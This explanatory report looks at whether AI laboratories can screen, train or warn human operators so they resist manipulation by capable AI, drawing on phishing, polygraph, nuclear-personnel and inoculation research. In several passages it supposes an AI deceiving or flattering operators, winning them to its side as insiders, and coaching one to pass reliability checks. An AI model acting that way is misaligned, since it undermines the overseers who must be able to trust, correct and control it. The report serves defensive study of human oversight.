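The most widely used personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Sommestad and Karlzén report that most tests of personality traits found no significant link with falling for phishing. This includes tests of agreeableness and the propensity to trust other people, the traits one would expect to matter most.

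Other reviewers have found many links between personality and susceptibility, but the findings conflict. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes one study in which more neurotic people responded more often to phishing emails that promised a prize. In another, neuroticism lowered trust and made people more likely to mistake genuine emails for phishing. These findings could both be true, since someone can be tempted by prizes but suspicious of other emails.

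Studies disagree partly because they count different mistakes. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, attribute the conflicting results to a lack of standard measures. They designed a 40-item task that counts both the genuine emails people reject and the fake ones they accept.

An operator who rejects everything an AI tells her is hard to deceive, but she will also ignore its correct warnings and may be replaced. Distrust doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Chen, YeckehZaare and Zhang (2018), in *Real or bogus*, tested how well business and finance staff at a large American university could identify phishing. The less trusting staff made significantly more errors, as did those who were more curious or less tolerant of risk. A laboratory that hired suspicious people for safety might therefore get operators who are worse at recognizing deception.

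### Intelligence, expertise and knowledge of AI

There is some evidence that clever or knowledgeable people are harder to manipulate. In a laboratory experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén cite, intelligence had a correlation of 0.27 with accuracy at detecting phishing. A student thesis, *The effect of different spear phishing e-mails on consumer vulnerability*, found that people who knew the typical signs of phishing were less vulnerable, although participants only said how they would respond to an email.

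The advantage is less clear in the field. Sommestad and Karlzén found 11 tests of whether self-reported security knowledge protects people from real phishing emails. In five, it did. Five showed no significant effect, and in one, more knowledgeable people were more susceptible. Modic and colleagues cite earlier fraud research which found that vulnerability isn't directly linked to intelligence and depends more on whatever briefly suspends careful decision-making.

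One likely reason for the difference is that laboratory participants know they are looking for fakes. The task measures how well they can detect deception when they try, and intelligence probably helps with that. In the field, people first have to suspect deception. An operator knows that an AI may deceive her, but after two hundred routine answers she may read the next one with as little suspicion as an employee reading email.

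Professional experience with deception helps little. Police officers and auditors are no better than novices at detecting lies face to face, according to research that Sommestad and Karlzén cite. Knowing the subject is more useful because it lets someone check a claim, as the maintainer could by reading the code.

Evidence on whether knowing about AI protects people is mostly anecdotal, and some cases suggest it doesn't. Lemoine was an engineer at an AI company, and two of the gatekeepers who released Yudkowsky's imaginary AI had been debating the dangers of AI with him. These cases show that expertise isn't sufficient protection, though it may still help.

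### Passing states

A person's mood or workload may affect how easily she is influenced as much as her personality does, but researchers have studied mood and workload much less. Only one of the tests in Sommestad and Karlzén's review concerned the recipient's situation, and that one was about warnings in a web browser. Those tests therefore can't show whether tired or stressed employees click more often.

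Some indirect evidence suggests that timing matters. The security company Cofense, which sends simulated phishing emails to its clients' employees, found that the success rate of one email about an online order rose from 4.4% to 18.4% between two quarters of 2018. Cofense suggests that people are less alert in busy periods, but it didn't measure alertness. One study found that people overloaded with email were less likely to respond to phishing, but it also indicated that they may pay less attention to signs of deception. Operators can't leave an AI's messages unread, so overload may make them less attentive without making them less likely to respond.

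Laboratory experiments on deception in general have found that a happy mood makes people more gullible than a sad or neutral one. If that holds outside the laboratory, flattery that lifts an operator's mood could make her easier to deceive, even when she doesn't believe the compliments.

The richest evidence on stress and isolation comes from Huang and colleagues' interviews with 71 fraud victims, whom they contacted with help from the police in Chongqing. Fraudsters often moved the conversation to a private channel and paid the victim small sums to build confidence. They then announced a problem, such as a frozen loan that only another transfer would release. Victims who had been hoping for a reward were now trying to avoid a loss, and several kept paying after the fraudsters' story had become inconsistent.

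Victims gave these accounts afterwards, and the researchers interviewed nobody who had been through the same pressure and refused, so we can't use them to measure how much stress raises the risk. But they do suggest that manipulators often create isolation and stress during the conversation, and a test at the hiring stage would miss both.

### The people most affected by conversational AI

The subgroup results from Hackenburg and colleagues measure AI's lead over human persuaders, so they don't show that everyone is about equally persuadable. Suppose AI moves one group by 20 points and humans move it by 14, while AI moves another group by 8 points and humans move it by 2. AI's lead is 6 points in both groups, but it moves the first group two and a half times as far as the second.

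Of the 14 participant characteristics tested, only two clearly changed the size of AI's lead. One was knowledge of the issue. The other was the participant's existing opinion, with a lead of 8.7 points among people who agreed relatively little with the policy beforehand and 3.7 among those who agreed more. This may partly be because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement. Both characteristics concern the topic, so they could be different for the same person on another question. All the participants had agreed to take part in conversations like these, and people who wouldn't do so may respond differently.

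Who is more susceptible also depends on which outcome is measured. In the petition experiments, AI mainly changed the attitudes of people who didn't support the cause, but the extra signatures it got came mainly from people who did. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) makes the same point in its review of earlier research, which found that people's characteristics affect how they respond to a persuasive bot, but that effects on beliefs, intentions and behaviour aren't interchangeable.

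Who is at risk of serious harm from chatbots is a separate question, and the evidence on it is weaker. Plausible risk factors include existing mental illness, loneliness, heavy use and a tendency to become attached. In the four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, people with stronger attachment tendencies ended up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more became more emotionally dependent on it. These findings were exploratory, and because the researchers couldn't assign people's attachment tendencies or trust, something else may explain them. Sharma and colleagues found that the worst conversations were concentrated in personal topics, but this may reflect what people in difficulty choose to talk about. OpenAI's figures can't show how much existing mental illness raises the risk.

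Even a strong risk factor would be a poor way to predict which individuals will be affected. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If a risk factor tripled that rate to 0.21%, about 998 of every 1,000 users with the risk factor would still show no signs that week.

### What a screener could use

Asking candidates whether they can resist manipulation is unlikely to help. People tend to believe they resist it better than others do, according to *Psychological manipulation*, from CREST, a British centre for security research. They may also not notice influence when it happens. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated a chatbot that shifted their moral judgements as no more convincing than a neutral one. A sample of 53 could miss a small difference, and people might notice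 an influence without calling it convincing. Still, it would be unwise to rely on operators to report that an AI has changed their minds.

Of the questionnaires, the Gullibility Scale has the best evidence that it predicts behaviour, but that evidence comes from one study of students and simulated phishing. StP-II was tested on a much larger sample, but only against self-reported outcomes, which it predicted weakly. Personality tests have the worst record because the same trait can be linked to higher susceptibility in one study and lower susceptibility in another.

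A screener could instead show candidates examples of manipulation and see how they respond. This seems closer to what they would face on the job, but in the phishing research, performance on written scenarios was related to real susceptibility in only one of three tests.

Past behaviour might be more informative. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs, in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, studied "repeat clickers", employees who repeatedly fall for phishing and pose a disproportionate risk to their organisations. Repeated clicking on unrelated emails suggests a trait, but some people will do it by chance. If 1,000 equally susceptible employees each have a 20% chance of clicking on each of five emails, about 58 of them will click on three or more. An employer would need to see clearly more than 58 before concluding that some staff are unusually susceptible.

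Researchers could run the same check with AI by having a chatbot try several unrelated, harmless approaches on the same people, weeks apart, and counting how many give in repeatedly. If the number were well above what would be expected by chance, there would be a trait worth testing for. If it were close to chance, a candidate who resisted one approach would be about as likely as anyone else to give in to the next.

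## Psychological screening of people who work with AI

If some people are reliably harder to manipulate than others, an AI laboratory could hire them as operators and keep everyone else away from its most capable systems. Two proposals from online debates about AI risk would do this, one mainly by testing people before they start the job and the other by testing them every time they talk to the AI.

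### Whom the proposals would admit

Under the first proposal, only a small group of employees, the "model whisperers", would talk directly to a newly trained model. The laboratory would look for candidates with low neuroticism, calmness under stress, and a personal and family history of good psychological health. It might also prefer people with little or no online profile and an unusual background. Every three months or so, it would recheck that each whisperer was healthy and still committed to the company's mission. When someone left, an exit interview would cover how favourably she viewed AI and whether she was still loyal to humanity.

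The case for the health criterion is that someone with a history of psychosis might be more likely to accept a false belief that a chatbot keeps confirming. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the extra risk, and a relative's illness is even weaker evidence of it.

Phishing studies conflict on whether neurotic people, who tend to worry and become distressed, are easier to fool. A less neurotic operator should be harder to frighten into a hasty decision, but one who worries more may be more likely to recheck the log.

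A small online profile gives an AI less material to infer an operator's personality and tailor its arguments to her. Evidence is mixed on whether tailoring makes arguments more persuasive, and the benefit of a small profile would shrink as the operator revealed more about herself over months of conversation. A small profile also makes her harder for the laboratory to investigate.

The preference for unusual backgrounds is based on the idea that an AI will predict typical people better than atypical ones. No experiment seems to have tested this.

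The second proposal would test operators for stress, fatigue and emotional stability before and after each session, while a small AI analysed their fleeting facial expressions and involuntary bodily reactions. The reason for repeated testing is that the same person may be easier to influence on some days than on others. If a test showed that an operator was exhausted, she could go home.

However, the proposal allows up to four half-hour sessions a day, so each operator could take eight tests a day, or 1,840 in a year of 230 working days. If 1% of tests raised a false alarm, a team of 20 would produce about 370 false alarms a year, and supervisors might well start to ignore them. The tests would also miss any manipulation that people enjoy. An operator who has just been flattered for half an hour may seem calmer and happier than before the session.

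The first proposal has a related problem. It rests on the tentative assumption that neither people nor software can easily detect manipulation. If that assumption is correct, an interview every three months is unlikely to detect it either, though it could still reveal illness or exhaustion.

### What AI companies check for now

No AI company appears to have said publicly that it screens staff for susceptibility to manipulation. Companies rarely publish their hiring checks, so some may do so without disclosing it.

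Public discussion of vetting at AI companies is mostly about spies and thieves. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies, which could include help with vetting personnel. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists personnel security as one of five needs in a plan to protect American AI from theft, tampering and sabotage.

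In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Screening questions about foreign contacts might uncover a connection like that, but they would not show that an operator with no such contacts and no debts is easily won over by an AI that seems to understand her.

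Security specialists call someone who misuses trusted access an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) extends the idea to AI systems that an organisation trusts and that cause harm in pursuit of their own goals. An operator who came to side with such a system would also be an insider, with access that the system lacked.

### Nuclear weapons and security clearances

The closest working precedent is the US military's programme for people who handle nuclear weapons or the systems that control them. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) requires a certifying official to judge each candidate on a background investigation, medical and personnel records, qualifications for the post and a personal interview. Candidates must be dependable, emotionally stable, loyal to the United States and positive about working with nuclear weapons. They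 also take drug tests. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) says that some people in nuclear command and control also face random polygraph examinations.

The checks continue after certification. The certifying official must observe certified staff frequently, and staff must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. Investigators repeat the background check every five years. If a concern arises, the official can suspend a person for three months at a time, up to a year, or move to revoke the certification. Revocation requires written reasons and a review by a second official.

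Psychological testing plays a limited part in the military programme. Medical staff read the candidate's health records and, if the records are inadequate, carry out an evaluation that includes a mental health consultation only "when indicated". The final decision is a "common sense judgment" about the whole person. The Department of Energy's similar programme gives psychologists a formal role. Its rules, which the legal website Lexaris reproduces, provide for approved clinical psychologists with doctorates to advise on psychological assessment.

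The military rules cover vulnerability to coercion or blackmail, but they include no measure of how easily someone is persuaded. It is also unclear how well the programme works. The armed services must report every year how many people they certify and decertify, but nobody can tell from these numbers how many of those removed would have done harm.

Continuous observation is probably the part most worth copying. A colleague who works beside an operator every day may notice when the operator starts to defend the AI or keep conversations with it private. This works only if the colleague isn't under the influence of the same AI.

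For top-secret clearances, investigators also interview former spouses, friends and neighbours, review psychiatric records and sometimes use a polygraph. Althaus and Baumann describe these checks in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, which discusses how to keep cruel and manipulative people out of powerful positions. They argue that such intrusion would be unacceptable for a routine job but that high stakes can justify it. It could also be justified for AI operators if it produced useful information. An investigator could ask a candidate's friends whether she has repeatedly fallen for scams, for example, but nobody knows whether the answers would predict how she behaves with an AI.

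### The polygraph and the problem of rare faults

A polygraph records changes in heart rate and other bodily processes while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the record to judge whether the person is lying. The US Department of Energy used polygraphs to look for spies among its employees. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and illustrated the difficulty of finding spies this way with an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that includes ten spies.

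The calculation assumes that the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, which means that if you tested a random spy and a random innocent employee, the spy would look more deceptive 90% of the time. The Council did not expect real polygraphs to be this accurate. An agency then has to decide how suspicious a result must be before someone fails.

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to spare innocent staff |
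|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of those failing who are spies | 0.5% | 5% |

Most of the problem comes from the base rate, the share of people who have the trait the test looks for. If the same polygraph tested 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The National Research Council notes that this reasoning applies to any test of similar accuracy, so a questionnaire or a brain scan would have the same problem.

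Doctors also use imperfect tests to screen for rare diseases, but they usually have a more accurate second test for people whose first result is positive. The polygraph has no such second test. The Council therefore advised that, if agencies used it for screening at all, they should investigate employees who failed and never act against them on the test result alone. It also warned that too much faith in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. A laboratory could easily make this mistake by giving operators wider permissions because they had all passed a test.

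Polygraph screening may still be useful because people believe it works, which leads some to confess and deters others from spying or applying for the job. Little of this carries over to screening for susceptibility to manipulation, because fear of a test can't make someone less easily swayed by flattery.

Six years after the review, the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed expanding, narrowing and abolishing the screening programme among the options.

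### How much a test could help

Highly susceptible operators are probably much more common than spies, so screening for them is more promising. Suppose 200 people apply for 20 posts, and ten of the applicants (5%) are highly susceptible. A test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity would flag eight of those ten. It would also clear 152 of the other 190 applicants and wrongly flag 38.

The test therefore flags 46 people, only eight of whom are highly susceptible. But only two of the 154 people who pass are highly susceptible. If the laboratory hired 20 people without testing them, the chance of getting at least one highly susceptible operator would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it hired only from those who passed, the chance would be 1 − (152/154)²⁰, or about 23%.

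That is a large improvement, although the laboratory loses 38 suitable applicants it may not have needed. The chance that the team includes someone an AI could exploit is still almost one in four.

The example also assumes a very good test. Under the Council's statistical model, 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity correspond to an accuracy index of about 0.88, close to the 0.90 that the Council thought polygraphs couldn't reach. Existing questionnaires are likely to be far less accurate. Suppose highly susceptible people score only a third of a standard deviation higher than others on a questionnaire, the difference used earlier to illustrate the Gullibility Scale. If the laboratory still cleared 80% of the other applicants, it would catch about three of the ten susceptible ones. The chance of hiring at least one susceptible applicant would fall only from 64% to about 59%.

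A laboratory could get more out of a weak test by hiring only the top scorers. If scores and resistance to manipulation both follow a bell curve, the top 10% of applicants score 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on average. Hiring only them raises average resistance by about 1.755 × *r* standard deviations, where *r* is the correlation between scores and resistance. With *r* at 0.2, the gain is 0.35 standard deviations, which would make the average recruit more resistant than about 64% of applicants. With *r* at 0.5, the gain is 0.88, and the figure rises to about 81%.

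The least resistant recruit matters more than the average one. Suppose the least resistant 5% of applicants count as highly susceptible. With *r* at 0.2, about 2% of the people hired would be highly susceptible, and a team of 20 would have about a 35% chance of including at least one of them. With *r* at 0.5, that chance would be about 4%.

A test with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore be useful, but nobody has shown that one exists. Scores on the StP-II questionnaire correlated at only 0.25 even with how believable people found scams, so a correlation of 0.2 with resistance to AI manipulation may be about the best achievable today. Hiring strictly by score would also leave no room to choose people for their technical skill. This could easily do more harm than good, because an operator who can read code can check what it does without relying on the AI's explanation.

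### No superhuman persuader to validate against

Psychologists establish that a test works by checking its results against a real outcome. They call this criterion validity, and the National Research Council describes it as essential. A screening test for operators would have to be checked against whether they give in to a superhuman persuader, which is impossible because no such persuader exists.

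The polygraph review had a similar problem. All 57 studies the Council used to estimate accuracy concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, and it concluded that their results couldn't justify using the polygraph for general screening. Inferring resistance to a superintelligent AI from resistance to phishing emails requires much more extrapolation.

A laboratory could validate its screening test against the best persuaders available and repeat this with each new AI model. If the same people kept resisting con artists, phishing and several generations of AI, the laboratory could reasonably expect them to do better than average against the next one. The test might still lose its value as AI improves, but the laboratory would have some warning.

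Even then, researchers would have to test about 5,000 people to see 50 give in to a serious request that works on 1% of them. They could study harmless requests much more easily, but someone who is easily talked into a harmless favour may firmly refuse to break a safety rule.

The first proposal is to test defences on AI models instead of people, by training a strong model to steer a weaker one towards chosen outcomes. This might help a laboratory compare rules for how operators and AI communicate, but it can't help the laboratory decide whom to hire.

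### Hidden illness and faked answers

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had hidden his treatment for suicidal tendencies from the airline. In *AI Safety*, the mathematician Edward Frenkel cites the crash as a reason not to rely on psychological tests for people who work on AI safety. He imagines a safety worker who secretly believes that humans should make way for superior machines and who would sabotage safeguards without remorse. Frenkel wants AI researchers to learn how buried painful experiences influence their behaviour. This might be good for them, but a laboratory would have no way to check the result.

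The crash shows how much screening depends on honesty. French investigators concluded that the co-pilot feared losing the right to fly, which gave him a strong reason to be dishonest. An operator who faces a mental health check every three months would have a similar reason to hide a problem. The crash doesn't show that screening pilots is useless, though, because nobody can count the disasters it has prevented.

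She may also have developed the problem because of her work. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues warn in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that testing AI systems by provoking harmful responses can harm the testers' mental health. A laboratory that dismissed testers for admitting such problems would treat them badly and teach their colleagues to keep quiet.

The nuclear programme has a better approach. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012), losing certification is not a punishment and does not necessarily count against a person for other duties. A laboratory could promise operators the same pay in another job if they reported a problem. The first proposal would rule this out. It forbids moving whisperers, even honest ones, to any other position in the company, in order to keep people whom an AI may have influenced away from its infrastructure and from long-term decisions.

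Applicants can also fake their answers. Anyone who wants the job can guess that they shouldn't agree with "I am easily flattered". Althaus and Baumann think that clever, malevolent people can easily beat questionnaires and interviews by lying. They consider reports from colleagues and former associates harder to fake, although a candidate may have charmed or bribed those people. Only a few personality tests hide what they measure by giving people a task, and these seem to have low validity.

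Screening for liars wouldn't find susceptible people, because most of them, unlike malevolent people, probably don't know they have anything to hide. It would be more informative to send operators harmless manipulative requests without warning, like simulated phishing emails. Operators should agree to these tests in advance, even if they don't know when to expect them.

Lying becomes a bigger problem once someone is in the job. An operator who has come to side with an AI will want to pass her next check so she can keep her access. If she can still talk to the AI, it could coach her on what to say.

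### A team with a shared weakness

Twenty calm, private people who all believe in the company's mission may be harder to manipulate on average than 20 people chosen at random, but they may also be vulnerable to the same approach. An appeal to the mission, such as a claim that a delay will let a less careful rival win, could work on most of them at once. The calculations above don't capture this because they treat each recruit as independent of the others.

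The preference for unusual backgrounds partly addresses this problem, provided that the recruits are unusual in different ways. A laboratory could also use its test only to reject the riskiest applicants and then choose a varied team from the rest. In the first calculation, this would leave 154 people to choose from for 20 posts, whereas hiring the top 10% by score would fill every post and leave no room to choose for variety.

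Checking operators' beliefs would make a team more uniform, and it could also mistake a reasoned change of mind for manipulation. For example, an operator who used to dismiss the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration may now take it seriously because an AI manipulated her or because she read a good argument. An interviewer can't tell which from the opinion alone. If the laboratory removed everyone who expressed such views, the rest would learn not to mention theirs. Blake Lemoine's managers were able to respond to his belief that LaMDA was sentient because he told them about it.

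### Privacy, disability and discrimination

Parts of both proposals would be hard for a private company to carry out legally. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act forbids employers from requiring a medical examination before offering someone a job. After making an offer, they may require one if everyone entering the same kind of job must take it. They may examine existing employees only if the examination is job-related and necessary for the business. A federal appeals court ruled in 2005 that the MMPI, a widely used psychological questionnaire, counted as a medical examination even though the employer claimed it used the test only to measure personality. Checks every three months would therefore need a strong justification.

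Another American law, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, bars employers from asking about the medical history of an applicant's family, with narrow exceptions. The part of the first proposal that concerns family history would probably violate this law.

In 1988, Congress banned most private employers from using lie detectors. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that an estimated 400,000 workers a year had suffered consequences after wrongly failing such tests. The ban exempts government agencies, so a government laboratory could give lie detector tests that an AI company can't. The EU's AI Act prohibits employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A company that wanted to analyse operators' faces for signs of emotion would have to convince regulators that the safety exception applied.

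Even legal screening may be unfair. Althaus and Baumann worry about tests that judge people by innate traits they can't change instead of their behaviour. They also point out that governments could misuse such tests by falsely labelling opponents as psychopaths. Similarly, a manager at an AI company who wanted to release a model quickly could decide that an operator who kept raising objections was no longer committed to the mission.

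The nuclear programme's written reasons and second review offer some protection against this. The programme also limits what officials learn about a person's health. If someone seeks treatment after a personal trauma, the medical adviser tells the certifying official the diagnosis and treatment but not what happened. A laboratory that copied these rules would still be subject to disability law. It might have less legal trouble with work samples, such as a test of whether a candidate checks an AI's claims and keeps to a rule under pressure, because these are less likely to count as medical examinations and are closer to the job.

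### Leaders and outside evaluators

Screening operators does not stop an AI from persuading the people above them. The first proposal would keep senior executives from talking directly to a new model, which should help for a while. But the executives would still read reports about the model, and they could talk to it freely once the company released it.

Existing programmes tend to check subordinates more strictly than those in charge. In the nuclear programme, the official who reviews certification decisions doesn't have to be certified unless other duties require it. Althaus and Baumann note that most elected and appointed positions in government require no test of personality, knowledge or intelligence. They think candidates for very influential positions have a reason to offer proof that they can be trusted. This might persuade some new chief executives to take a test, but it gives little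 leverage over founders who already run their companies.

The first proposal would also bar outsiders from working as whisperers. AI companies are moving in the opposite direction. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its internal models and systems. These evaluators may be as easy to manipulate as anyone else, but they can report problems that a company's leaders would prefer to ignore. Excluding them would remove a check on those leaders, who are not screened themselves.

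If OpenAI insisted on screening the evaluators itself, it could reject the ones most likely to criticise it. An independent body would be better, and it could test the company's executives as well. Its results would matter only if someone had the power to act on them. For a chief executive, that is usually the board, whose members would also need to be hard to persuade.

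## Training, warnings and labels

If a laboratory can't reliably identify people who resist manipulation, it could try training the people it has. The proposal to test operators before and after each session would also require them to take courses in handling stress, thinking critically, resisting flattery and keeping personal information from the AI. It gives no evidence that these courses would work. But psychologists have tested ways to protect people from misinformation, and large employers have trained staff to resist phishing, so we have some idea of what training can achieve.

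### How inoculation works

Inoculation means exposing people to a weakened or labelled form of a manipulative technique so that they resist it later, much as a vaccine prepares the body for an infection. It usually starts with a warning that someone may try to mislead them. They then see a weak example, such as an invented post that uses alarming language to support a poor argument, and learn how to refute it or practise doing so. The format can be a text, a video or a game such as *Bad News*, in which players learn six common misinformation techniques.

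*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* describes a randomised trial of a five-day game that made people better at recognising misinformation. The improvement seemed to come from understanding persuasion better, not from feeling more threatened. If that is generally true, teaching operators how persuasion works would protect them better than frightening them with stories about superintelligence.

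A meta-analysis of 42 studies, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation made misinformation seem less credible by 0.36 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 64% of inoculated people would find it less credible than the average uninoculated person does. Inoculated people also found true information slightly more credible (0.20 standard deviations) and were slightly more willing to share it (0.09). But inoculation had no clear effect on their willingness to share misinformation. This is discouraging for protecting operators, whose actions matter more than their credibility ratings.

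The benefits also fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Texts and videos could still work after a month, whereas the effect of games seemed to wear off faster. Reminders designed to strengthen memory of the lesson helped. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an earlier experiment in which the benefit of a 15-minute game was gone after two months, but lasted the full three months among people whom researchers kept testing. The five-day COVID game had no lasting effect, so more training doesn't necessarily mean longer protection.

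### Sharper judgement or general distrust

Someone who calls every claim false will catch all the false ones, so researchers testing whether training improves judgement must also check how trainees treat true claims.

Suppose an operator flags 60% of false claims and 30% of true ones before training, and 75% and 45% afterwards. She now catches more falsehoods, but mostly because she has become more suspicious of all claims. Signal detection theory separates her ability to tell true from false from her general readiness to flag claims. It measures that ability as *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the share of false claims she flags, *F* is the share of true claims she flags, and *z* converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve. Her *d′* rose only from 0.78 to 0.80, so she is hardly any better at telling true from false. If 10 of an AI's next 1,000 claims are false, she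 will catch one or two more of them than she would have before training, but she will also flag about 150 more true ones.

Researchers disagree about how much inoculation makes people distrust information in general. In the meta-analysis, people found true information more credible after inoculation, whereas general distrust would have made it seem less credible. But *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) found no evidence that playing *Bad News* made people better at distinguishing true from fake Indian news headlines.

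*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested whether inoculation increases distrust, as recent studies had reported. One of its inoculations, which concerned accuracy, improved only people's judgement of false statements that argued for delaying climate action, and the improvement was tiny (0.11 standard deviations). It made practically no difference to how well they judged true statements on either side, or false statements in favour of climate action, which is reassuring about distrust.

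Part of the disagreement may come from the test material. According to *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, researchers had mostly tested *Bad News* and similar training on fictitious posts they had written themselves. They chose the misleading posts mainly for using a technique from the game, and some of those posts contained some truth. Someone who has learned to spot emotional language will do well on such a test. In real life, this skill helps her tell truth from falsehood only if false claims use emotional language more than true ones do. An honest AI may also use emotional language when it warns of a dangerous fault.

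People may also fail to use what they have learned. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, accept that inoculation helps people recognise techniques when researchers ask about them directly. It was much less clear that people would notice the techniques unprompted, and the results in a social media feed were limited. An operator reading a log would also have to notice techniques without being asked about them.

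Inoculation probably improves people's judgement a little, for a few weeks, on material that resembles the training. The evidence that it makes people distrust everything is weaker than critics sometimes suggest, but there is also little evidence that it would help with unfamiliar material.

### Operators who think they are immune

Operators can take a course on manipulation, agree with all of it and still assume that it applies only to their colleagues. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues found in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002) that people resisted manipulative advertising mainly after learning that they had fallen for it themselves. Telling operators that AI can manipulate people may therefore achieve little unless they also experience this manipulation themselves.

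A laboratory could arrange this fairly easily. For example, the analysts in Anthropic's experiment would learn a memorable lesson if they were told that a coin toss had determined what their AI agents would argue for. An AI could also persuade a trainee operator of a false answer to a harmless technical question in her own field, and the trainer would then show her the correct one.

Such an exercise could backfire with people who pass it. They would have resisted one attempt, perhaps by luck, and would leave more confident. Ordinary inoculation has a similar side effect. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) had 196 people judge 18 fake headlines before and after playing either *Bad News* or an unrelated game. Those who played *Bad News* became more confident as well as better at spotting the techniques. That is fine if their confidence matches their improvement,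 but an operator who stays confident after her skill fades may check less than she did before the course.

### What phishing training achieved

Many employers already send staff simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks the link lands on a page that explains the mistake and gives advice. This practice, called embedded training, is the closest large-scale test of whether training protects people at work.

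*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned them to five groups and sent each person one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four groups, they saw a training page that was either static or interactive, and either general or about the email they had just clicked on.

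Training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with an interval from 5.0% to 13.7%. In absolute terms, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often. These figures include people who never clicked and so never saw the training, so the effect on those who did see it was probably larger. The choice of email mattered far more than training. About 2% of people clicked on an email about resetting an Outlook password, and 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

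The vacation email fooled 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group, so training made no visible difference. This is more worrying than training's small average effect, because a capable AI would choose the approach most likely to work.

The hospital also could not have solved the problem by identifying the gullible employees and training only them. In the first month, 9.7% of staff clicked, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had not clicked on any of the seven earlier emails.

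Hospital staff also had to take a longer security course every year. People who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date. The hospital didn't randomise the timing, but it depended largely on when people had joined, so those who had taken the course recently probably weren't more careful to begin with.

The results were weak partly because few people read the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and people completed the training in only 24% of visits. Those who finished an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than others in the interactive groups. Ho and colleagues think the training itself may have helped, because people who finished a static page showed no such improvement, as they should have if careful people were simply more likely to finish. This argument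 is reasonable but not decisive. Finishing an interactive session required answering every question, while finishing a static page required only clicking a button at the bottom, so the people who finished interactive sessions may have been more careful to begin with.

Other trials have also had discouraging results. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a 15-month study of 14,000 employees, showed a page of optional training to half of those who clicked on a phishing email. In the half offered training, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. The training may have made people more susceptible, perhaps because they felt safer afterwards, but the click counts don't show why.

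Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, found that embedded training helped by periodically reminding people of the threat, not through what it taught. They conclude that phishing is a problem of attention more than knowledge, even for the most susceptible employees. Ho and colleagues report that trained employees in that study did no better than those who only got emails warning of consequences if they failed again. An experiment listed in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) fits this explanation. Ten days after training, people who had learned mindfulness techniques were less likely to fall for a request for their university password than people who had learned more rules for spotting phishing or had no training.

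Operators should benefit more from training than hospital staff do. A nurse who clicks on a fake email has patients waiting, but an operator's job is to be careful with the AI, and her employer can require her to finish the course. Volunteers in laboratory studies of phishing training, who sometimes spent 15 minutes on it, generally improved more than employees did. But the results on attention apply at least as strongly to operators. After months in which nothing has gone wrong, an operator still needs to remember, on the day it matters, that the AI might deceive her, and frequent reminders may become routine.

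### Labels and warnings about AI

Some governments require or have considered requiring labels on AI-generated content, partly in the hope that people will read it more critically. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025). Each person read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about who wrote it.

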